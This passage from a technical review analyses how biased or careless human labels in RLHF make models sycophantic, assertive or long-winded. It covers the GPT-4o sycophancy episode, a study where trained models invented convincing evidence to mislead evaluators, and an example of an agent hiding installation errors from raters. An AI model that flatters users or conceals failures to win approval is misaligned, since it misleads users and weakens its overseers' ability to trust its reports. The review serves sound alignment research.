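Here $e$ is the average distance between the true and fitted win rates on pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer, and all those win rates must lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Dividing by $\delta(1-\delta)$ is necessary because log-odds change quickly near 0 and 1, so a small error in a win rate there becomes a large error in reward.

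The guarantee is weak for biases of realistic size. In Pukdee and colleagues' misspecified synthetic data, the fitted win rates were off by 6.6 percentage points even with the most labels. If $e = 0.066$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound ensures a positive gap only when $B$ exceeds 0.73, which means raters would have to choose agreement about 67% of the time. A bias of 0.24 is far below that threshold, although it may still produce a positive gap.

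Shapira and colleagues also construct a case in which $B$ and the mean reward gap have opposite signs. Two agreeing and two correcting answers have win rates that no reward can match, with $B = 0.32$ but a mean reward gap of −0.07. The positive $B$ comes from a single pair, in which the agreeing answer wins 98% of the time. Across all pairs, weighted by how often the language model gives each answer, agreeing answers win only 48% of the time. The best Bradley-Terry fit must reproduce that overall win rate, though it cannot reproduce the individual ones.

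### How optimisation enlarges a small gap

Shapira and colleagues write the ideal result of reinforcement learning as the starting probability of each answer $y$, multiplied by $e^{\beta r(y)}$ and rescaled. Here $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 otherwise. After training, the frequency of agreement is $\mathbb{E}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]$, with both averages taken over the starting model's answers. Subtracting the starting frequency $\mathbb{E}[g]$ gives

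$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}.$$

Agreement becomes more common if, among the answers the model already gives, those that agree with the user have a higher weight $e^{\beta r}$ on average than those that don't. The same is true of any other behaviour.

For example, suppose 30% of the starting model's answers agree with the user, and every agreeing answer has a reward 0.5 higher than every correcting one. With $\beta = 4$, each agreeing answer gains a weight of $e^{2} = 7.4$ relative to a correction, so the new frequency of agreement is

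$$\frac{0.3 \times 7.4}{0.3 \times 7.4 + 0.7} = 0.76.$$

| Optimisation strength $\beta$ | Agreement with a gap of 0.24 | Agreement with a gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no optimisation) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 35% | 41% |
| 2 | 41% | 54% |
| 4 | 53% | 76% |
| 8 | 75% | 96% |

In the middle column, raters choose agreement 56% of the time. At $\beta = 4$, this slight preference turns a model that usually corrects the user into one that usually agrees. The effect also depends on the starting model. If only 1% of its answers agree, a gap of 0.5 at $\beta = 4$ raises that share to just 7%.

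The mean reward gap determines whether agreement rises or falls only when optimisation is weak. In the example with ten agreeing answers, the mean gap was slightly negative. Suppose those ten together make up 30% of the starting model's answers, in equal shares. Agreement falls, very slightly, only while $\beta$ is below about 0.1. It rises to 37% at $\beta = 1$ and 66% at $\beta = 4$. The offensive answer lowers the mean, but training soon makes it too rare to matter, and the other nine all score higher than the correction. Training can therefore make a model sycophantic when most agreeing answers narrowly outscore the correction, even if the mean gap is negative.

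Exceptionally high rewards have an even stronger influence. A few responses with such rewards can reverse the trend in agreement as $\beta$ grows, turning a rise into a fall if they correct the user or a fall into a rise if they endorse the user's view.

With best-of-$N$ sampling, which keeps the highest-reward answer out of $N$, only the order of the rewards matters. In the example with a uniform gap, the selected answer agrees with the user whenever at least one of the $N$ does. The probability of this is $1 - 0.7^N$, or 76% for four answers and 94% for eight. A uniform gap of 0.01 would have the same effect as one of 0.5. In practice, answers of each kind vary in reward, so an answer that disagrees with the user can still score highest, which weakens the effect.

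### Measuring the tilt in reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the assistant's. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate and correct any mistake. They scored all 128 answers with public reward models trained on human comparisons, which ranged from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

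The agreeing answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, with similar rates for all three reward models. A reward model with no bias either way would score agreeing answers higher on about half of prompts by chance, so this result is not evidence of a general bias towards agreement. The reward favoured correction on most prompts, but on the large minority where it favoured agreement, further optimisation should increase sycophancy.

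Best-of-$N$ sampling with a different language model confirmed the prediction. As $N$ grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. Some pattern like this was to be expected, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. But the test also shows that a gap measured on answers written to instructions carries over to answers that another model gives without such instructions.

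The experiment measures reward models, not raters directly. A reward model may favour agreement because its raters did, or because it generalised badly from labels that had nothing to do with false beliefs. The two instructions may also have produced answers in different styles. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or warmth, and a reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would score the agreeing answers higher whatever they claimed. In one of their prompts, the user guesses the assistant's favourite colour, so there is no mistake to correct.

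Real reward models combine many preferences, so optimising against them can increase some kinds of sycophancy and reduce others. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, which was trained partly on the labels they analysed. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses less often adopted a user's wrong answer or repeated a user's wrong attribution of a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, repeated misattributions and feedback slanted towards the user's opinion both became more common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had also contributed.

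The outcome also depended on the quality of the correction. On 266 common misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time, but it usually preferred a correction that explained the error. Human raters sometimes chose the persuasive wrong answer too, perhaps more because they couldn't check it than because they wished to please.

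Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed sycophancy being amplified during training, using AI judges instead of human raters. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and had a language model write a scoring guide for each. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. They then trained one small model to satisfy each guide and another to satisfy its opposite. The average difference in inappropriate agreement between the two groups was 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. For 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. AI judges, which Shapira and colleagues suggest using to avoid human raters' bias, can therefore acquire the same bias from their scoring guides.

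### Sycophancy from neutral labels

A model's sycophancy does not prove that its labels were biased. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open language model trained with DPO on answers written by other models. They asked it factual questions it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers. DPO raised the rate of switching to a wrong answer from 12% to 32%.

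The preference data did not favour agreement. About 6% of the chosen answers and about 6% of the rejected answers agreed with a view the user had expressed. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. By the standard of Shapira and colleagues, training on these labels should have reduced sycophancy.

Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that wrote the answers. In half the pairs, a large model had written the chosen answer and a small one the rejected answer, and the large model gave way to challenges 22.5 times as often. DPO trains a model to resemble the writer of the chosen answers and differ from the writer of the rejected ones, and the trained model apparently picked up habits that no individual pair displayed. Training on that half of the data alone produced a rate of 35%, while training on it with the labels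 reversed produced 0.6%. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible had little effect.

These labels did not come from human raters, so the result does not show how much human bias contributes to sycophancy elsewhere. But a developer who checks labels for a bias toward agreement and finds none has ruled out only one cause of sycophancy.

### Subtracting the bonus

If raters add a bonus for agreement, a developer can try to subtract it. Let $A(y)$ be 1 when an answer agrees with a false belief and 0 otherwise. Shapira and colleagues propose training on the corrected reward

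$$r(y) - \lambda A(y), \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. In the example with a uniform gap of 0.5, the formula gives $\lambda = 0.5$, and agreement stays at 30% however strong the optimisation. They prove that among all the models that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model, this penalty produces the one closest to ordinary RLHF, as measured by KL divergence. The penalty leaves the relative probabilities of any two corrections unchanged, so it preserves what the reward model has learned about their quality. It also leaves in place whatever sycophancy the starting model had.

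Calculating a separate $\lambda$ for every prompt takes a lot of compute, and the values may not carry over to new prompts. A developer can instead choose one penalty that keeps average agreement at its starting level, but this corrects some prompts too much and others too little.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a penalty of this general form. They trained a simple classifier to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activations, and subtracted its score from the reward. They asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and used each reward to select the best of up to 32 replies. As the number of replies grew, the selected feedback depended more on the user's opinion under the ordinary reward and less under the corrected one. They left the effect on other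 qualities for later work, and nobody has tested whether the minimal penalty of Shapira and colleagues preserves more of RLHF's benefits.

How well the penalty works depends on the detector that supplies $A(y)$. Suppose it flags 80% of agreeing answers and never flags any others. In the uniform example with $\beta = 4$, the penalty cancels the advantage of the flagged answers, but the agreeing answers that the detector misses keep their weight of 7.4. Training therefore favours these missed answers. Agreement rises from 30% to 49%, and about two thirds of the agreeing answers after training are undetected. These answers might build on the false belief or leave out the objection without ever endorsing the belief outright.

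The detector must also penalise agreement only when the user is wrong. Otherwise, it trains the model to contradict people who are right. For factual questions with known answers, a developer can prepare prompts where it is clear whether the user is wrong. But the moral and interpersonal claims on which Chatbot Arena's voters most favoured agreement seldom have known answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

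In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers. These were early conclusions, and OpenAI published no experiment separating the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

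The thumbs data in this episode differ from the comparisons discussed so far, though observers sometimes cite the episode as proof that human raters make models sycophantic. A user who clicks a thumb judges a single answer to their own question, often with a stake in hearing that they are right, whereas a paid rater compares two answers under written instructions. OpenAI did not mention paid raters' comparisons in its account or explain what its primary signal consisted of. If that signal included such comparisons, they had helped hold sycophancy back.

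An invented example shows how a change of weights could have this effect. Suppose agreement with a false belief scores 0.3 below correction on the primary signal and 0.7 above it on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the combined gap is −0.1, and at $\beta = 4$ agreement falls from 30% to 22%. If its weight is raised to 40%, with both signals and the biases of both groups of people unchanged, the gap becomes +0.1 and agreement rises from 30% to 39%.

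Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because they will favour answers that repeat their own mistakes. Separate raters would share those mistakes less often. The GPT-4o episode fits this conjecture but doesn't test it. A proper test would have prompt writers and independent raters label the same pairs of answers.

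OpenAI's checks before the release had a related weakness. The company let a small number of users try the update, and they seemed to like it. But users who reward agreement with a thumbs-up will probably also prefer the more agreeable model in a trial, so the trial could not reveal the bias, just as held-out labels cannot reveal a bonus that all the raters share. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the trial users seemed to like it.

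## Judging what cannot be checked: confident style and convincing wrong answers

Raters who favour agreement may know that the agreeable answer is wrong. Other raters choose a wrong answer because they can't see the mistake or don't have time to look for it. They judge by visible signs such as a confident tone, plenty of detail or a log without error messages. A reward model fitted to their choices learns to reward those signs, even if the raters use them only to judge accuracy.

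### Factual errors in an assertive tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects the errors that raters notice. Five language models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. The researchers instructed the models to write assertively, cautiously, in complex language or in simple language. Crowdworkers, who saw the requests and answers but not these instructions, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table leaves out answers that refused the request.

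| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.09 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 0.20 |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 0.24 |

Crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many errors as the researchers did in ordinary answers, and less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. Complexity made little difference. The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay rates imply that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

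The ratios are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two answers. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. The fall in the crowdworkers' own reports from 7.1% to 2.2% is better established, because they marked about 300 answers per instruction.

Missed errors can make a reward model favour assertiveness even if no rater prefers it. Suppose a factual error makes an answer worse by 2 points, and raters compare it with a correct answer that is equally assertive. Raters who notice the error choose the flawed answer 12% of the time, and the others choose it half the time. If 57% notice the error when the answers are less assertive, the flawed answer wins 28% of comparisons and the fitted penalty is 0.93 points. If only 9% notice it when the answers are more assertive, the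 flawed answer wins 47% and the penalty is 0.14 points. The reward model therefore penalises errors much less in assertive answers.

Crowdworkers gave higher overall quality scores to more assertive answers, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may sound more assertive.

### Length, and how reward models exaggerate it

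Raters can see an answer's length more easily than they can check its claims. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared the preference for longer answers in three datasets with the preference reward models learned from them. Of the three, only WebGPT, a set of long answers to questions, contains comparisons by hired human raters.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Reward gain not explained by length |
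|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack | Upvotes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27% |

For the last column, they grouped answers by length and measured how much reinforcement learning raised the reward within each group. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from answers getting longer, from an average of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230. The 2% figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%.

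The WebGPT raters slightly preferred longer answers, which had a 55.7% win rate. That rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.23, part of which may reflect useful detail. If rewards and lengths are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.72 between them means that the reward model scores the longer of two answers higher about 76% of the time. Some increase over the raters' rate is legitimate, because a reward model averages out the noise in individual choices.

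But the labels didn't require the reward models to rely so heavily on length, which was an easy pattern to learn. Singhal and colleagues added training pairs in which the losing answer to one question beat the winning answer to another. The correlation between reward and length fell to 0.35, while accuracy on the original kind of comparison rose slightly, from 61.5% to 62.5%. They also found that the original models kept giving similar scores to both answers in most training pairs, and that when they scored the losing answer much higher, it was usually the longer one.

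Removing the imbalance from the data was less successful. When Singhal and colleagues selected WebGPT pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation disappeared but accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the same selection left a correlation of 0.62.

### Training models to convince evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. They used two language models with 7 billion parameters, small and old by 2026 standards. One answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark.

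Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five people with experience in reading and answering questions had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and take most people around 15 minutes to read. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The researchers compared the QuALITY judgments with answers that people had established without a time limit, and the program judgments with the benchmark's full set of tests.

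| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, reward for passing two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely improved. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, which random mistakes alone cannot explain. When defending a wrong answer, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read and more often passed the students' simple tests while failing the full set. Most evaluators became less accurate, although they spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs.

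A later review challenged the claim that ordinary RLHF caused these changes. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the three experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the review reports that Wen defended the setup as realistic.

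The original results are therefore weak evidence about how often RLHF produces misleading answers. They are still some evidence that hurried evaluators can be fooled more by some wrong answers than by others, since the alleged bugs concern the training of the models that wrote the answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, but they dispute that this experiment proves standard training had that effect.

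### Rewarding what raters believe happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, derive such an incentive from a small change to the Bradley-Terry model. A rater sees an observation $o$, such as a log file, and not everything the AI did. Write $\bar r(o)$ for the average reward over all the things the rater thinks may have happened, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. The rater then chooses according to

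$$P(o_A \text{ beats } o_B) = \sigma\big(\bar r(o_A) - \bar r(o_B)\big).$$

With enough labels, the fitted reward converges to $\bar r$, up to a constant, so it rewards the AI for how good its work looks to the rater.

In one of their examples, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and then may try to install a second package. It can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention the second package, the agent may never have tried to install it, or it may have failed and hidden the error. Suppose a failure lowers the reward by 5 points and hiding it lowers the reward by 1 more. A rater who sees no mention of the package thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, so the believed reward is $0.2 \times (-6) = -1.2$.

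| What the agent did | What the log shows | True reward | Reward the rater believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not try | Nothing | 0 | −1.2 |
| Failed and reported it | An error | −5 | −5 |
| Failed and hid it | Nothing | −6 | −1.2 |

The true rewards imply that the hidden failure should beat the reported one only 27% of the time. The rater chooses the hidden failure with probability $\sigma(3.8)$, or 98%. The rater's values are correct and the choice is reasonable given the log, but the reward model will give higher scores to agents that hide their errors.

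The rater favours honest reporting only if the suspected chance of a hidden failure exceeds 5/6. But at 90%, the rater estimates the reward for an empty log at −5.4, so an agent that sensibly skips an installation likely to fail looks worse than one that tries and openly fails. Lang and colleagues prove that when raters' limited view leads training away from the best behaviour, the AI makes raters overestimate its work more, gives up real value so that they underestimate it less, or does both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.

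A perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves would avoid these errors on average. But the agent changes during training, so a suspicion that was accurate when raters labelled the data may later be far too low. If the trained agent always attempts the installation and hides every failure, an empty log always means a hidden failure, but the stored labels still reflect a 20% suspicion.

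Raters' beliefs about a system can affect their choices even when they see everything it did. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, using videos of simulated cars. One group first watched a car drive well, another watched it drift between lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. A fast drive may be good for a skilled system to imitate but dangerous for a clumsy one.

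After removing people who failed attention checks and equalising the groups, the researchers compared 46 people per group, using only choices made with extremely high confidence. Those who had seen the bad driving preferred the cautious car more than those who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no introductory video. The study did not involve chatbots, but it suggests that developers should record what they tell raters about a system, because the same behaviour can receive different labels.

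### When flips depend on the answers

The correction for random flips assumes that every pair has the same flip rate. If raters miss errors more often in some answers than in others, each pair $x$ has its own flip rate $\varepsilon(x)$, and its recorded win rate $p'(x)$ depends on that rate.

Suppose the better answer should win 80% of the time on every pair. On most pairs, raters can check the answers, and errors flip 10% of the labels. On the rest, the worse answer is convincing, and errors flip 60% of the labels.

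| | Answers raters can check | Convincing wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs | 80% | 20% |
| Flip rate | 10% | 60% |
| Recorded win rate of the better answer | 74% | 44% |
| After correcting for the average flip rate, 20% | 90% | 40% |
| After correcting for each group's own flip rate | 80% | 80% |

Correcting for the average flip rate makes the win rates less accurate in both groups, even though the average is exactly right. The correction exaggerates the better answer's lead on the pairs raters can check and moves the other pairs' win rates further in the wrong direction. Correcting for a constant flip rate below one half multiplies every win rate's distance from 50% by the same positive number, so it can never reverse a wrong majority.

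*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a flip rate for each pair during DPO. A logistic regression predicts the rate from the two answers' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and the rewards that DPO implies. The training loss is the negative logarithm of $p'(x)$ for the recorded winner. When the estimated flip rate is above one half, training favours the recorded loser, as it does in Luo and colleagues' method when the weight is below one half.

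The method of Xu and colleagues can learn that raters make more mistakes on long or difficult pairs, but it is less suited to a shared preference for long answers. For each of the three quantities, the regression uses the two answers' average and the size of their difference, but ignores which answer has more. If the raters who add 0.8 to a long answer compare it with a short answer that is truly better by 0.5, the short answer's win rate falls from 62% to 43%, which a flip rate of 80% would reproduce. If the long answer is better by 0.5, its win rate rises from 62% to 79%. No flip rate can reproduce that rise, because flips can only move a 62% win rate to between 38% and 62%.

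The flip model fails to describe the installation example for the same reason. Flipping every label would raise the hidden failure's win rate from 27% to 73%, but the rater's false belief raised it to 98%. A false belief can create a strong preference where the true preference is weak.

Estimating flip rates from the labels alone also has a more basic problem, which is that different true win rates can produce the same recorded one. A recorded win rate of 44% could come from a true rate of 80% with 60% of labels flipped, a true rate of 20% with 40% flipped, or a true rate of 44% with none flipped. Xu and colleagues prove that their loss recovers the right preferences if the flip rates are accurate, and that the estimated flip rates converge if the preference model is accurate. In practice, the method has to learn the flip rates and the preference model together. It relies on language models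 learning general patterns before they memorise noisy labels, so it may not correct a bias that most raters share, because that bias is also a general pattern.

### Modelling what raters know

Some methods model the rater instead of the pair. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well each rater's feedback is expected to match their real values. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. This adjustment needs information about when raters can judge well, such as their expertise or the time they had.

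When several raters label each pair, a developer can try to estimate each rater's reliability from how often they agree with the others. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) alternates between estimating which answer is truly better and estimating how reliable each rater is. In the standard calculation for independent raters, a rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters. But if most raters trust confident answers and one rater looks up the facts, the careful rater disagrees with the others on exactly the pairs that the others get wrong. The method will then give the careful rater too little weight, unless there are enough other pairs on which careful checking leads to agreement.

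In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modelling the features that raters believe are present. In an early robotics experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a robot hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of it. A developer who knew about this mistake could treat the evaluators' approval as evidence that they valued grasping, and then reward actual grasps.

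In their model, a rater's score for an answer is the sum, over features, of how much of the feature the rater believes is there, multiplied by how much the rater values it. Suppose the features are accuracy, with value $v_1$, and assertiveness, with value $v_2$. If the rater always believes an answer is exactly as accurate as it is assertive, an answer with assertiveness $a$ gets the score

$$v_1 a + v_2 a = (v_1 + v_2)\,a.$$

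The developer can learn only the sum $v_1 + v_2$ from the labels. A rater who cares only about accuracy and one who cares only about assertiveness make the same choices, so the developer cannot tell them apart even knowing exactly what both believe. To separate the two values, the developer needs answers whose accuracy the rater judges independently of their tone. Lang and Forré prove a general version of this condition, in which the rater's beliefs must vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. They suggest using the internal representations of large AI models to approximate what raters believe, but have not tested the idea.

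Lang and colleagues found the same kind of gap in the installation example. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, a reward of 5 for each produces the same labels as a reward of 0 for the ordinary success and 10 for the one with suppressed errors. The second pair of rewards would encourage the agent to suppress errors. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version that was given the rater's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the agent still learned to hide its errors.

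Outside information can settle some of these cases. A developer can have experts check a sample of answers without a time limit, or give raters the complete log. If raters choose the wrong answer on 60% of 200 checked pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, which is enough to show that the majority is misleading on pairs of that kind. To learn why raters favour assertive answers, the developer could also tell some of them which claims are true before they choose. If the preference disappears, the raters had been using tone to judge accuracy. If it remains, they like the tone itself, and the developer has to decide whether the model should cater to that preference.

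## Careless, automated and hostile labels: OpenAI's contractors in 2026

Raters who trust a confident tone are still trying to compare the answers, but others click at random, hand the task to a chatbot or vote for the worse answer on purpose. In September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media published two reports about contractors who help train OpenAI's models. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) described hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and then rate and critique several replies. It drew on internal documents and one person who works with the prompts. The following week, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) added more documents and accounts from four anonymous contractors.

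| What the second report says | Basis |
|---|---|
| OpenAI projects can include more than 10,000 contractors | An internal document |
| Contractors must not use AI for the work | An internal document, three contractors and a company statement |
| Contractors have lost their jobs for using AI | Two contractors, and what a contractor presented as their own termination letter |
| Contractors use AI "all the time" | One contractor |
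| A contractor chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output | That contractor's own account |

Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to an extract of the article on Slashdot (2026). The contractor who sabotaged labels had worked for various AI companies, so that account is not specifically about OpenAI.

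No one published an error rate. The number of dismissals is a poor substitute because it depends on both how many people cheat and how many get caught. Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. The first two signs appear only in written critiques, so they can't help reviewers distinguish a random choice between two replies from a considered one.

Contractors were using AI to do their labelling before these projects. Fortune's *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023) reported that many contractors on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had started doing so.

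### How much contamination reverses a majority

Contamination means that a fraction $c$ of the data comes from some other, arbitrary process. If the intended process favours answer A with probability $p$ and the other process does so with probability $q$, A's recorded win rate is the same weighted average as for raters with no opinion:

$$p' = (1-c)\,p + c\,q.$$

The formula holds regardless of why the other labels are wrong, so $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1. Symmetric flips are the special case $q = 1-p$. Suppose 55% of careful raters prefer A.

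| Source of the other labels | Chance of choosing A ($q$) | A's win rate with 10% contamination | Contamination needed to reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clicks | 50% | 54.5% | Never reverses |
| Raters who reverse their own honest choice | 45% | 54.0% | More than 50% |
| An AI tool that picks B nine times in ten | 10% | 50.5% | More than 11.1% |
| Hostile votes, always for B | 0% | 49.5% | More than 9.1% |

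A loses its majority when $(1-c)p + cq < \tfrac12$. For any $q$ below one half, rearranging gives

$$c > \frac{p-\tfrac12}{p-q}, \qquad\text{and with } q = 0, \qquad c > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

The second expression is the smallest contamination that can reverse the result. Below that threshold, the result stands whatever the other process does. The threshold rises with the strength of the true preference, from 2% for a preference of 51% to 17% for 60%, 33% for 75%, 44% for 90% and 50% for a unanimous preference.

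The table also suggests that a lone saboteur is less dangerous than hostile votes in general. Someone who picks the answer they think is worse reverses their own choice, so if their judgment is like everyone else's, such raters would have to supply more than half the labels to reverse a result. Contamination of 10% does its full damage only if the hostile raters all vote against the answer that most careful raters prefer, which requires coordination or a shared rule such as "choose the longer one". The contractor who sabotaged labels told Cox that it might make little difference because hundreds of others were rating too, which is probably right for uncoordinated sabotage.

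A small share of hostile labels can still distort the results on a single topic. Suppose 1% of a dataset's labels are hostile, and all of them concern one topic that makes up 5% of the comparisons. Hostile votes are then 20% of the labels on that topic, enough to reverse any majority preference favored by less than 62.5% of the other labels.

An analyst can use the same formula to bound the true preference. If at most a fraction $c$ of the labels on a pair is contaminated, the true preference lies between $(p'-c)/(1-c)$ and $p'/(1-c)$. With $c$ = 10%, a recorded win rate of 49.5% for A gives a range of 44% to 55%, so the better answer is unknown. A recorded rate of 60% gives 56% to 67%, so A is ahead even if every contaminated vote was for A.

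### Allowing any fraction of the data to be wrong

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) builds such a budget into training. It assumes an attacker who inspects the whole dataset and can then arbitrarily change the labels, the features that describe what the raters compared, or both, in up to a fraction $c$ of the data. This assumption is harsher than the mixture above because the attacker can choose which comparisons to spoil.

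They fit the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood. If $\theta$ stands for the reward's parameters and $N$ for the number of comparisons, the fit is

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta\; \max_{|S| = (1-c)N}\; \sum_{i \in S} \log P_\theta(\text{label}_i).$$

The inner maximum keeps the subset $S$ of labels that the reward fits best. Finding the exact answer is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates between dropping the fraction $c$ of labels that the current reward makes least probable and refitting the reward to the others. Dropped labels can return in a later round, and the process stops when the fit hardly improves. Before the first round, the algorithm filters and rescales the features in case the attacker has altered them.

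A reinforcement learning method that also tolerates corrupted data then finds a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. When the data are too limited to determine the reward, the algorithm keeps every reward that fits them almost as well as the best one. It looks for a policy that does well compared with a reference policy under the least favourable of these rewards.

The guarantee assumes that the untouched labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that rewards are bounded weighted sums of known features, and that the developer knows $c$. It also depends on coverage, or how well the comparisons span the features. If very few pairs differ in accuracy, for example, an attacker can spoil nearly all the evidence about how much accuracy matters by corrupting a few labels.

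| Coverage assumption | Growth of the possible loss with $c$ | Factor at $c = 1\%$ | Factor at $c = 10\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs vary enough in every combination of features | Roughly $c$ | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| The data cover the target policy's average features well | $\sqrt{c}$ | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Pairs vary wherever the target policy's features do | $c^{1/4}$ | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The loss here is the target policy's reward minus the trained policy's. With the best coverage, reducing contamination from 10% to 1% shrinks the bound about tenfold. In the last row, the same reduction cuts it by less than half. Mandal and colleagues assume enough data for the contamination term to dominate, and collecting more labels does not reduce that term.

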